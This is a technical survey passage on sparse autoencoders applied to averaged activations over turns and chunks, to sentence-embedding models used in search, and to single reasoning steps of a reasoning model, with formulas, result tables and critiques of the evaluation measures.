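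$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

A value of 1 means that the feature's rise above its usual level remains in full after $\tau$ tokens, and 0 means that it has disappeared. As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence coherent but removes any common subject. The signal faded more slowly in the real documents. Earlier feature strengths also helped to reconstruct later activations, though less so at greater distances, and they did not help when they came from the control texts.

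So activations do carry slow components that a token-level SAE is not trained to represent as slow. But when Luo and colleagues trained SAEs that learn a rate for each feature, the rates varied widely. Most features were fast, and only a small share were slow. Averaging over a long span should therefore help with a minority of the properties in an activation and weaken the majority. That may be worthwhile for someone who wants to know what a reply is about.

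### Turn-averaged SAEs

In June 2026, Der and colleagues applied the idea to chat conversations, using one turn as the span. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a public collection of a million conversations, took the activations at layer 19, about 70% of the way through the model, and averaged them over each of the assistant's turns. They then trained a standard BatchTopK SAE to reconstruct these averages. An average has the same dimensions as a single activation, so they didn't need to change the SAE's architecture or training code. The dictionary had 32,768 features, with 128 active per turn on average.

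The data contained about 1.58 million turns, or 266 million tokens, so averaging cut the number of distinct training samples by a factor of nearly 170. One pass over the averages took about an hour and a half on four H100 processors. The language model still has to process every token to produce the activations, so averaging reduces computation only in the later steps. The turn-averaged SAE was trained for three passes over its data and the token-level SAE for one, but the turn-averaged SAE still had only 48 distinct turns per feature, compared with about 8,100 tokens per feature for the token-level SAE.

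An SAE that only ever sees averages has no way to describe a particular token. Der and colleagues therefore also built two hybrids. Both start from the fact that an activation is the turn's average plus a deviation:

$$x_t = \bar{x} + (x_t - \bar{x})$$

The decoupled version trains one SAE on the averages and a second, completely separate one on the deviations. Adding the two outputs reconstructs a token:

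$$\hat{x}_t = \mathrm{dec}_c\big(\mathrm{enc}_c(\bar{x})\big) + \mathrm{dec}_f\big(\mathrm{enc}_f(x_t - \bar{x})\big)$$

The first term is the same for every token in the turn, and the second changes from token to token. Each SAE gets 64 of the 128 places in the code, and this split is one more setting to choose. The separation also causes a problem for tracing how features affect each other. Removing a turn-level feature shifts all the activations in the turn, and therefore their average, by the same amount. This leaves the deviations from the average unchanged, so the second SAE's output doesn't change either.

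The nested version uses a single SAE whose first $h$ features form an inner part. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \big\|\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t)) - x_t\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|\mathrm{dec}_h\big(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x})_{[0:h]}\big) - \bar{x}\big\|^2$$

For the first term, the whole dictionary reconstructs each token. For the second, the encoder receives the turn's average and sets every feature outside the inner part to zero before selecting the strongest ones, so the inner features have to reconstruct the average by themselves. They can also help reconstruct tokens, so the division of labour is only a tendency. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 4 balanced the two tasks differently, and Der and colleagues chose 1.

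They tested every SAE on both kinds of input, using turns that it had not seen in training:

| SAE | Error on single tokens | Error on turn averages | Active features | Features (inner / outer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 1.799 | 0.097 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Token-level | 0.162 | 0.355 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Nested | 0.167 | 0.116 | 128 | 16,384 / 16,384 |
| Nested, smaller inner part | 0.169 | 0.120 | 128 | 8,192 / 24,576 |
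| Decoupled | 0.212 | 0.128 | 64 + 64 | 16,384 / 16,384 |

The turn-averaged SAE has a normalised error of 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from an SAE that always outputs zero. The token-level SAE also reconstructs averages poorly, though its error of 0.355 is far smaller. This may be because, as in the ten-token example, rebuilding the average from token features would take ten features at strength 0.3, and an encoder that keeps only strong responses discards most of them.

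The errors of 0.097 on averages and 0.162 on tokens have different targets, so the lower one doesn't show that averages are easier to describe faithfully. Averaging removes the variation within turns, so turn averages lie closer together than single activations do, and a constant guess has a lower error on them. If, say, the overall mean made up 80% of their squared length, always guessing it would score 0.2, and an error of 0.097 would still leave nearly half the variance unexplained. Comparisons within a column are sounder, and there the nested SAE came within 0.02 of the best score on averages and within 0.005 of the best on tokens. The decoupled version was worse on both, at least partly because each of its halves had only 64 active features.

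Turn-level features can easily dominate in the nested SAE. When Der and colleagues used it to encode the tokens of a turn and summed the codes, about 99% of the 128 leading features came from the inner part.

Turn averages also depend heavily on who is speaking. SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns reconstructed the user's turns much worse, with an error at layer 21 of 0.272 for the user and 0.088 for the assistant. Training on both roles reduced the user error to 0.101 and left the assistant error at 0.088. How well a turn-level dictionary decomposes an average therefore depends on the kind of text it was trained on, and a dictionary for user requests, essays or source code needs to be trained on averages of that kind.

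### Predicting the neighbouring passage

An SAE trained to reconstruct an average is still rewarded for encoding any wording or formatting that survives the averaging. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues separated how much text a code describes from what the code has to predict, two choices that turn-averaged SAEs combine. They split ordinary documents into chunks and trained three kinds of SAE on the chunks' mean activations, $\mu$.

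Mean-Chunk works like a turn-averaged SAE. With $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ for the SAE's output when it reads the mean of chunk $A$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_A\,\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2$$

Cross-Chunk reads one chunk and has to predict the mean activation of the chunk next to it, in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\Big[\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\Big]$$

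Both formulas omit a constant that rescales the activations and a small term that reactivates features that have stopped firing. For Cross-Chunk, the language model must process the two chunks separately, with position numbers restarting and no attention between them. Otherwise the second chunk's activations would contain information about the first, and the SAE could use that information instead of what the passages have in common.

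A small example shows why the second loss favours different information. Suppose the mean of chunk $A$ contains a volcano feature at strength 1 and a date-list feature at strength 2, and the code has room for only one of them. The date-list feature is the better choice for rebuilding $A$, because it reduces the squared error by 4 and the volcano feature reduces it by only 1. Now suppose the code must predict $B$, which is certain to contain the volcano feature at strength 1 and contains the date-list feature at strength 2 with probability $q$. The best guess for the date-list feature is its expected strength, $2q$, which reduces the expected squared error by $4q^2$. The volcano feature still reduces it by 1, so the date-list feature is the better choice only if lists of dates carry over to the next passage more than half the time.

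The loss rewards information that recurs across passages, and not all of that information is about meaning. An article's subject usually carries over from one passage to the next, but so do its language, layout, boilerplate and the author's habits of phrasing. Cross-Chunk should discard details that appear once and keep anything that marks the document as a whole.

Joint-Chunk combines the two tasks. It encodes the chunk once, uses the full code to rebuild the chunk's own mean, and uses only the first half of the dictionary to predict the neighbour:

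$$\ell_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\|\hat{y}_{\text{self}}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\|\hat{y}_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right]$$

The constants $b_{\text{self}}$ and $b_{\text{partner}}$ are the errors from always guessing the average target, and dividing by them puts the two tasks on a similar scale. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.25$, which gives the chunk's own mean 80% of the weight. Wang and colleagues describe this value as a random choice, and they also tested three others.

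The activations came from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and had 4,096 numbers each. Every dictionary had 65,536 features, with 128 active on average. The training text was one billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed collection of English-language text and code, split into chunks of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of neighbouring chunks, covering all 25 combinations of lengths. Two token-level SAEs, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a temporal one, were trained on the same tokens. Because the data, language model and dictionary size were fixed, any difference between Mean-Chunk and the BatchTopK SAE comes from averaging, and any difference between Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk comes from the target.

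Both changes had an effect. In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of features were high-level, about twice the share in the BatchTopK SAE, although its training did not reward capturing information from beyond a single chunk. Cross-Chunk did best at finding another passage from the same document, a task close to the one it was trained on.

### Scores against different targets

The fraction of variance explained can't rank these SAEs, because their tasks differ in difficulty. Rebuilding a vector that the SAE has just read is always possible in principle, but nobody can predict a passage perfectly from the one beside it. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each SAE's score by the score of a reference that has the same inputs and targets:

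$$\text{reference-normalised fidelity} = \frac{\text{variance explained by the SAE}}{\text{variance explained by the reference}}$$

For reconstruction, the reference copies its input and explains all the variance, so Mean-Chunk's 93.8% is an ordinary fraction of variance explained. For prediction, the reference is a dense neural network, with no sparsity constraint, that learned to predict the neighbouring mean. It explained 67.7% of the variance, which is high for a passage the network never saw. Part of this probably reflects broad differences between documents, since knowing that one chunk is program code makes the next much easier to predict.

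The normalised score is a reasonable measure of how much a sparse code loses compared with a good unrestricted method for the same task. Scores for different tasks still aren't comparable, because copying is perfect by definition, whereas the dense network is only as good as its design and training. A better network would lower every score that uses it as a reference. Joint-Chunk at its main setting explained 92.6% of the variance in its own chunk and 67.0% in the neighbour. Relative to their references, these scores become about 93% and 99%, but this doesn't mean that the code describes the neighbour more faithfully than its own chunk.

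The different settings of Joint-Chunk make the difficulty plain. The combined score weights the two tasks by 1 and $\alpha$, in the SAE's results as well as in the references':

| $\alpha$ | Variance explained, own chunk | Variance explained, neighbour | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9263 | 0.6698 | 0.9355 |
| 0.5 | 0.9163 | 0.6701 | 0.9350 |
| 1.0 | 0.9045 | 0.6662 | 0.9367 |
| 1.5 | 0.8966 | 0.6621 | 0.9378 |

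From the first row to the last, the SAE gets worse at both tasks, but its combined score goes up because a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the task whose reference is easier to match. Wang and colleagues explain this and report the two components separately. Scores for token-level SAEs raise a similar problem, because single activations vary in ways that chunk averages do not.

### Averages as mixtures of topics

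The features of an averaged span tend to look like themes, and older work on topic models helps explain why. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics. In the best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation, each document has its own topic proportions, and each word comes from one topic drawn according to those proportions. The model ignores word order, treating the text as a bag of words.

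Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, carry this over to vectors that represent whole documents. In their model, a document's vector $D$ is a sum of many contributions, each with a strength $\lambda_n$ and a direction $w_n$ that depends on its topic, plus some noise:

$$D = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n w_n + \varepsilon$$

They then ask which topic strengths $a$ are most probable for a given vector. Under suitable assumptions, the answer is the non-negative $a$ that minimises

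$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|D - Wa\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|a\|_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions. This is the SAE loss with an L1 penalty. The error term comes from assuming Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the penalty from assuming that large total strengths are exponentially less likely. A fixed limit on the number of active features, as in BatchTopK, leads to a similar result.

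The derivation requires many small contributions, nearly identical directions for all contributions from one topic, and topic strengths that are independent of each other. Girrbach and Akata had embeddings in mind, but the average of a span fits the first requirement almost literally, because it is a sum of $|T|$ activations, each divided by $|T|$. In their illustration, vectors built from 500 contributions per document form a smooth cloud around the point that the topic proportions predict, while vectors built from only five fall into separate clumps that suit the SAE's loss poorly. By this reasoning, averages of long passages should behave like mixtures of topics, but averages of very short spans should not. Independence is doubtful at any length, because topics such as medicine and statistics occur together far more often than chance would predict.

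Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are better suited to surveying the themes in a collection than to controlling a model one feature at a time. This is in some tension with Wang and colleagues' steering tests, in which Mean-Chunk scored higher than the token-level SAEs.

Like a pooled code, the average doesn't depend on the order of the activations. But unlike the words in a topic model, each activation already reflects the text before it. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have different averages because the model computes different activations for the same words. The average retains information about word order to the extent that the activations encode it.

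The average also gives no position for a feature, but a simple calculation recovers some of this. Before it applies a threshold, the encoder is linear. If $w_i$ is the encoder's direction for feature $i$ and $c_i$ its constant, then

$$w_i \cdot (\bar{x} - b) + c_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big[w_i \cdot (x_t - b) + c_i\big]$$

A feature's response to the average is exactly the mean of its responses to the individual tokens, so an analyst can list which tokens raised the response and which lowered it. This partly answers the complaint that span features can't be traced to words. An analyst should read the token responses cautiously, though, because the encoder was never trained on single tokens.

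### Equal weight for every token

A plain mean weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose a user pastes a 1,990-token report into a chat and adds a ten-token instruction to translate it into French. The instruction determines what the assistant should do, but it makes up only half a percent of the tokens, so the average of the user's turn will mostly reflect the report.

Models also don't spread information evenly over positions, and Der and colleagues leave the question of how this interacts with averaging to future work. In Luo and colleagues' SAEs, the slow features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and the fast features at nouns. If information about a passage collects at a few such tokens, a mean over all of them dilutes it. A weighted mean could give these positions more influence, but someone would have to choose the weights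 or train a network to produce them.

Persistent SAEs offer an alternative to one span with equal weights, by letting each feature have its own timescale. The encoder first computes an ordinary sparse code $a^{(t)}$ for the current token. Each feature then updates a running state:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. Training sets each $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. The state is a weighted sum of past strengths, where the token $\tau$ positions back has weight $(1-\lambda_j)\lambda_j^{\tau}$. At $\lambda_j = 0.5$ the weight halves with every token, and at 0.999 it takes about 690 tokens to halve. A feature for a suffix can therefore respond to the current word alone, while a feature for the topic draws on several paragraphs.

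With this arrangement, if the shared feature in the ten-token example becomes active once, its state can lower the error at many later tokens, so the loss now rewards the SAE for representing something that lasts. Luo and colleagues also tried adding running states to an already trained token-level SAE, but the jointly trained version did better. That version explained about as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE (0.93 against 0.94 on Pythia, and 0.73 for both on Gemma). It adds only one number per feature, needs no boundaries in advance, and can run while a text is still being written, whereas a mean over a turn can't be computed until the turn is complete.

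However, it produces a separate state at every token instead of one code per span, so the user has to decide which state represents the passage. The slow features were also harder to describe. Descriptions of the slowest 1% scored 0.84 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the faster half of the dictionary. The test may have put the slow features at a disadvantage because it used the sparse codes of single tokens instead of the accumulated states.

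### Length, boundaries and a fixed budget

A chunk of fixed length can straddle a change of subject. If its first half deals with tax law and its second half with gardening, both topics enter the average at half strength. The code may then miss both topics, or include both and so resemble the code of an article on tax rules for gardeners. Shorter chunks reduce this risk, but their averages keep more information about individual words. Wang and colleagues trained on several lengths at once, which makes a dictionary usable across that range but does not determine which length is right for a given text.

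The training loss also involves a choice about how to weight chunks of different lengths. Mean-Chunk counts each chunk once, so a token in a 32-token chunk has 16 times the weight of a token in a 512-token chunk. Weighting each chunk by its number of tokens instead would make the dictionary favor information that remains after averaging over long chunks.

Finally, BatchTopK has no rule that increases the number of active features when a longer span covers more subjects. It lets some inputs use more features than others, but it keeps only the strongest activations in the batch, which can put long spans at a disadvantage. Suppose the ten-token span from the first example shares a batch with a two-token span built the same way, and only two activations are kept across the batch. The short span's token features have activations of 1.5 and fill both places. The long span is left with no active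 features, although its shared feature is the more informative one. The effect could be small in practice, because trained SAEs have far larger budgets and batches, and a long text may also have more topics that are strong throughout.

Der and colleagues took this furthest when they encoded whole documents with their turn-averaged SAE. For a financial text of 26,920 tokens, 128 features is one for every 210 tokens. The features they list for a 30,023-token research paper on drawing realistic grass in real time concern computer graphics, video games, programming, deep learning, machine-learning research and academic writing, but not grass.

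## Decomposing the output of sentence-embedding models

A sentence-embedding model is trained to turn a whole text into one vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines use embeddings to match queries with documents. The average of a chatbot's activations also summarizes a text, but the chatbot isn't trained to produce that summary.

Decomposing sentence embeddings has two advantages for someone who wants one sparse code per span. First, each text already has exactly one vector, so the SAE needs no pooling rule. Second, texts with similar meanings already have similar vectors. "The flight left late" and "Our plane took off behind schedule" share no important words, so their token codes may have little in common. But a good embedding model gives them nearly the same vector, and an SAE will then usually give them similar codes.

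### How a text becomes one vector

Most embedding models start out as ordinary language models. They process a text's tokens and either average the last layer's vectors or take the vector at one fixed position. Unlike the averages in a turn-averaged SAE, this vector is used to train the model itself. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and train the model with a contrastive loss like the one for temporal SAEs, with whole texts in place of neighbouring tokens. The loss is low when the question's embedding is more similar to the matching passage's embedding than to those of unrelated texts.

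The training pairs determine what information the embedding has to keep. Suppose a patient asks whether a drug relieves migraine. "The drug relieves migraine" and "The drug does not relieve migraine" both answer the question, so training on such pairs encourages the model to place both sentences near the question and does little to separate them. If the embedding loses the negation, a dictionary trained on the embeddings cannot recover it.

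An SAE can also show why two texts count as similar. Let $f$ and $g$ be the codes of two texts with embeddings $x$ and $y$. Leaving aside the constant offset and the reconstruction error,

$$x \cdot y \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

If the feature directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, this is close to $\sum_i f_i g_i$, a sum over the features that both texts share. An analyst can then list the features that make a document match a query, although many small overlaps between directions can add up to a sizeable error.

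### Features of scientific abstracts

In 2024, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* trained separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. An OpenAI model had turned each abstract into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The SAEs had 3,072 to 12,288 features, with 16 to 128 active per abstract. Many features stood for technical subjects, such as the cosmic microwave background. One responded to papers that criticise or refute a theory, which is a property of an abstract as a whole.

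The normalised error followed a power law in the number of features $n$:

$$L(n) = c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between 0.12 and 0.18, so doubling the dictionary size cut the error by only 8% to 12%. Doubling the number of active features cut the error by about a fifth. The error ranged from 0.23 for small dictionaries with 16 active features to 0.09 for the largest with 128 active features. But the features of larger and less sparse dictionaries were harder to describe, probably because they were more specific.

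To measure this, GPT-4o wrote a description from the five abstracts that activated a feature most, and a smaller model predicted whether the feature would be active on six others. The median correlation between prediction and truth was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 in machine learning. This is a fairly easy test, since three of the six abstracts were random ones without the feature, and most of these would be about unrelated topics.

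A workshop version of the study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), reports in its abstract that embedding SAEs had higher interpretability scores than SAEs trained on language-model activations. The longer paper doesn't make this comparison, and its results are a reason for caution, because the same method and embedding model gave very different scores in two fields. Comparing embedding SAEs with token-level SAEs would require the same texts and equally difficult negative examples.

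The researchers also looked for families of related features. They linked two features if one was active in more than a tenth of the abstracts that activated the other. They kept the strongest links that formed a tree and pointed each link from the more frequent feature (the parent) to the rarer one (the child). One astronomy family, for example, was about machine learning and included features for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family with a reliable description. In one astronomy dictionary, parents and children occurred together about 11 times as often as two children of the same parent, which fits a hierarchy well. In the machine-learning dictionary with 9,216 features, the ratio was only 1.2.

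Some results suggest that embeddings capture wording as well as meaning. In the astronomy dictionary with 9,216 features, the features for Lyman break galaxies (LBG) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models of the universe both had luminous blue variables (LBV), a type of star, as their closest match in a smaller dictionary. These subjects have little in common besides their similar abbreviations. Some nearly parallel features in the two fields' dictionaries also shared wording but not meaning, such as those for substructure in galaxies and subgraphs in machine learning.

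### Turning a statement into a question

In early 2024, the Prism project showed a feature's effect by decoding an edited embedding back into text. Most embedding models have no decoder, so Prism used a text autoencoder, which compresses a sentence into one vector and then regenerates the sentence from it. The project trained its SAEs on about 31 million English sentences. One SAE had about 8,000 features for 1,024-dimensional embeddings, and GPT-4 wrote the feature descriptions.

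One edit started from a statement that interventions in a model's latent space (the space of its embeddings) allow precise changes to text that combine naturally. The encoder first produces the sentence's embedding $x$. The editor then chooses a feature described as interrogative sentence structure, with direction $d_q$, and adds it at some strength $\delta$:

$$x' = x + \delta\, d_q$$

Finally, the decoder generates a sentence from $x'$, in this case "Insights into how can we make precise changes to the latent space's text output?" This is recognisably a question and is still about precise changes to text, but its grammar is faulty and it no longer mentions combining edits.

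Part of the trouble is that feature directions overlap. Suppose the encoder's direction for a feature of uncertainty has an inner product of 0.3 with $d_q$. Adding the question feature at strength 2 then raises the response of the uncertainty feature by 0.6, although nobody asked for a more hesitant sentence. Prism's remedy was to search for an embedding whose whole code matches the intended one. If $t$ is the original code with only the question feature changed, the search minimises

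$$\|f(x') - t\|_2^2$$

by gradient descent, starting from the simple sum. In the project's examples, this preserved more of the original wording. It seemed to suit narrow edits best, such as adding a number, while simple addition worked better for broad changes of topic or style. That may be because a nautical sentence should activate several nautical features at once.

All of this evidence comes from hand-picked examples, and the project acknowledged that prompting a larger model was still a better way to edit text. Still, the edits show that a feature's direction affects what this particular decoder writes. The autoencoder has to regenerate the exact sentence, so its embeddings must also retain details of form. The dictionary had features for bulleted lists and for texts that begin with the letter L.

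### Do the features preserve search results?

Search provides a more systematic test, because it shows whether the SAE keeps the similarities for which developers trained the embeddings. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained SAEs on embeddings of 8.8 million web passages from BGE, an open embedding model. A small squared error doesn't guarantee that the right passage stays closest to a query, so they added a second loss:

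$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLD}} = \sum_q \sum_{d \in D^{+}} P(q,d)\,\log\frac{P(q,d)}{P(\hat q,\hat d)}$$

Here $P(q,d)$ converts the similarity between a query and each of its relevant documents $D^{+}$ into a probability, and $\hat q$ and $\hat d$ are the reconstructions of $q$ and $d$. The loss therefore penalises changes in relative similarity. The researchers measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank, the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. They tested on MS MARCO, the collection used for training, and on others from BEIR.

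| What the search compares | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.361 | 0.370 |
| Reconstructions, 128 active features | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| Sparse codes, 128 active features | 0.331 | 0.298 |
| Sparse codes, 32 active features | 0.272 | 0.242 |

With 128 features, the sparse codes lost 8% of the original score on the familiar collection and 19% on the others. Without the additional loss, they scored only 0.276 on MS MARCO, so an SAE trained only to reconstruct embeddings can miss much of what makes them useful.

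Not every feature is meaningful, even when the ranking stays intact. For a passage on divorce lawyers' fees, one of the five strongest features had a description that mentioned both judges and Wimbledon, apparently because both involve courts. Kang and colleagues also raised the score to a perfect 1.0 by strengthening, in each relevant document, the feature most active in the query. But they used the relevance labels to decide which documents to change, so this demonstrates control over the ranking rather than a better search engine. They call the relationship between features and search results correlational.

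Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied SAEs to E5, another open embedding model, using embeddings of 3.8 million single sentences from Wikipedia. An SAE with 12,288 features, 32 of them active per sentence, explained 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. One with a third as many features explained 91.4%.

Shin and Kim cite the low average overlap between feature directions, a cosine similarity of 0.041, as evidence that the features are distinct. But two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.025, so a low value is weak evidence that the features stand for separate concepts. GPT-4o-mini labelled the features from the sentences that activated them most strongly and could reject incoherent features, but no second model tested the labels on new sentences. Some labels describe topics,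 such as reviews of songs and damage from storms. Training for similarity evidently does not remove surface cues, though, because other labels describe sentences with "There is" and mentions of the number 21, and a feature for "Ajax" responded to the football club, the warship and the Greek hero.

To steer a search, Shin and Kim set one feature of the query to zero. Before the edit, a query about a long-jump record at the Olympic trials returned sentences about jumping. After they removed the jumping feature, most of the top five results were about other Olympic records, although one was still about a long jumper. They give four examples and no overall success rate. The edited query was a reconstruction, so some of the change could come from reconstruction error. Searching with the unedited reconstruction would separate the two effects.

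*Disentangling Dense Embeddings* had compared this kind of editing with having a language model rewrite the query in words. For 50 queries in each field, the researchers weakened one feature, strengthened another, and asked a different language model to identify the changes from the new search results. When the edited query kept a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model was about 20% more accurate than it was with the rewritten queries. The test used only features with very reliable descriptions.

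### Interpreting a text and interpreting a model

When the aim is to understand a collection of texts, it matters little that the features belong to the embedding model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as what makes headlines attract readers and what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches. They trained an SAE on the texts' embeddings, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions serve as hypotheses, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. On three real datasets, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the other methods.

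They also prove how good a description has to be. Let $Z$ indicate that a feature is active, $\hat Z$ that the described concept is present, and $Y$ an outcome between 0 and 1. If $S$ is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature or concept, then

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision},\,\text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\,\Pr[Z = 0]\}}$$

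Suppose headlines with an active feature beat a rival headline 65% of the time and other headlines do so 45% of the time, a difference of 0.20. Suppose also that precision and recall are both 0.9, and that both the feature and the concept are absent from 95% of headlines. The right-hand side is then about 0.105, so the described concept must make a difference of at least 0.095.

The proof makes no assumption about how any model works. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Position* that, in practice, once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the activations. This labeling exposes false hypotheses, but it can't reveal hypotheses that the embedding was unable to suggest. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to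 control for variables such as a text's topic, since a feature might otherwise predict the outcome only because it correlates with one of them.

The features of a sentence embedding can't explain why a chatbot wrote a reply, because the embedding depends only on the text. A refusal gets the same code whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. The features may show that the refusal is apologetic, but not anything the chatbot represented internally and didn't write down. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model had finished the first line of a couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot, and a feature for "rabbit" was already active. The model later ended the second line with that word. Embedding the first line with a separate model would not have revealed the plan. An encoder trained on a model's reasoning steps has the same limitation if it receives only the written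 steps.

The features can explain behaviour if the embedding model is the system being studied, as in a search engine. Even here, *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) criticises earlier work for interpreting the embeddings and largely neglecting the search results. In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) propose building the search engine on SAEs, so that it compares sparse codes directly. If the score is the sum of $f_i g_i$ over shared features, each feature's contribution to a ranking can be calculated exactly. A feature like "Ajax" could still match a question about the football club with a page on Greek tragedy, but the reason for the mistake would be visible.

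## Decomposing single steps of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer. One step sets up an equation, another solves it, and a later one checks the result or switches to a new approach. Each of these functions takes multiple tokens to express. The word "so", for example, can begin a conclusion, a doubt or a restatement, and only the rest of the step shows which. Steps are also convenient for testing a feature dictionary, because researchers can often determine whether a step is correct and use that as a label.

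### Where a step ends

*TRACES* (2026) lists four ways of cutting reasoning into steps: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special tokens or changes in the model's uncertainty, and by asking a language model to do it. It finds no consensus on what a step is. A common choice is to split at blank lines, which reasoning models put between paragraphs without being told to. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this an accepted default with limited empirical validation. The main precedent it cites is PRM800K, a dataset in which people graded solution steps separated by line breaks.

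*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split chains of reasoning at blank lines and found that about 82% of the segments contained a single kind of mental process, 16% contained two and 2% contained more than two. In a sample of 100 chains, splitting at sentences instead raised the share of single-process segments from 73% to 89%, but also raised the average number of segments per chain from 112 to 182. Splitting a derivation this way can also leave sentences that may make little sense alone.

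### The activation at the line break

Zhang and colleagues call their method RISE. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 solve 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Then they ran each problem and its solution through the model again and recorded the activation at the line break ending each step.

The model also uses the line break between steps to predict how the next step begins. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that, in one set of solutions, about 90% of occurrences of "Wait" and over 92% of occurrences of "Alternatively" came right after a blank line. An activation that predicts these words must contain some information about whether the model is about to reconsider. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that, in a model that checks solutions, the line break before each paragraph of checking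 may already encode whether the model tends to accept or reject the step being checked. A feature at a line break can therefore describe the step before it, the step after it, or both.

To find features for particular behaviours, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking or other. These labels agreed with a simple keyword list on more than 85% of steps. On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, the features most active in reflection and backtracking formed compact clusters, while those for other steps were scattered. The researchers discarded features that responded strongly to several behaviours and averaged the directions of the remaining reflection features. They had trained the dictionary without labels, but used labels to choose what to steer with.

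With $w$ for the reflection direction, scaled to length 1, the intervention changes the activation $h$ at the last token of each step to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,w$$

At $\alpha = -1$ this removes the component along $w$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it doubles it. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\alpha$, but its results and its worked example fit a plus sign.) On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the number of reflection steps followed the strength of the intervention:

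| $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

Removing the direction completely still left 81% of the reflection steps, so the model must have other ways of starting to reflect. The directions also worked outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the backtracking direction could raise the number of backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3 or lower it to 6.5.

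These directions came from the model's final layer, so no further layer processes the changed activation, and attention at later positions doesn't read that layer's output. The change can therefore directly affect only the choice of the next token. It makes an opening such as "Wait" more or less likely, and the model then continues from whatever it has written. This does affect the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the feature plays any part in the checking itself. An intervention in a middle layer could test whether it does.

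Zhang and colleagues also used RISE to look for behaviours that are hard to label. One is confidence, which here means that a few tokens get most of the probability. A model can be confident in this sense and still make a mistake. They scored every feature, adjusting the scores so that adding the feature directions, weighted by score, made the model's next-token predictions as certain as possible. Steering with the top-scoring features cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. When they combined three of these directions, with weights learned separately for each problem, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points, with 13.69% fewer tokens.

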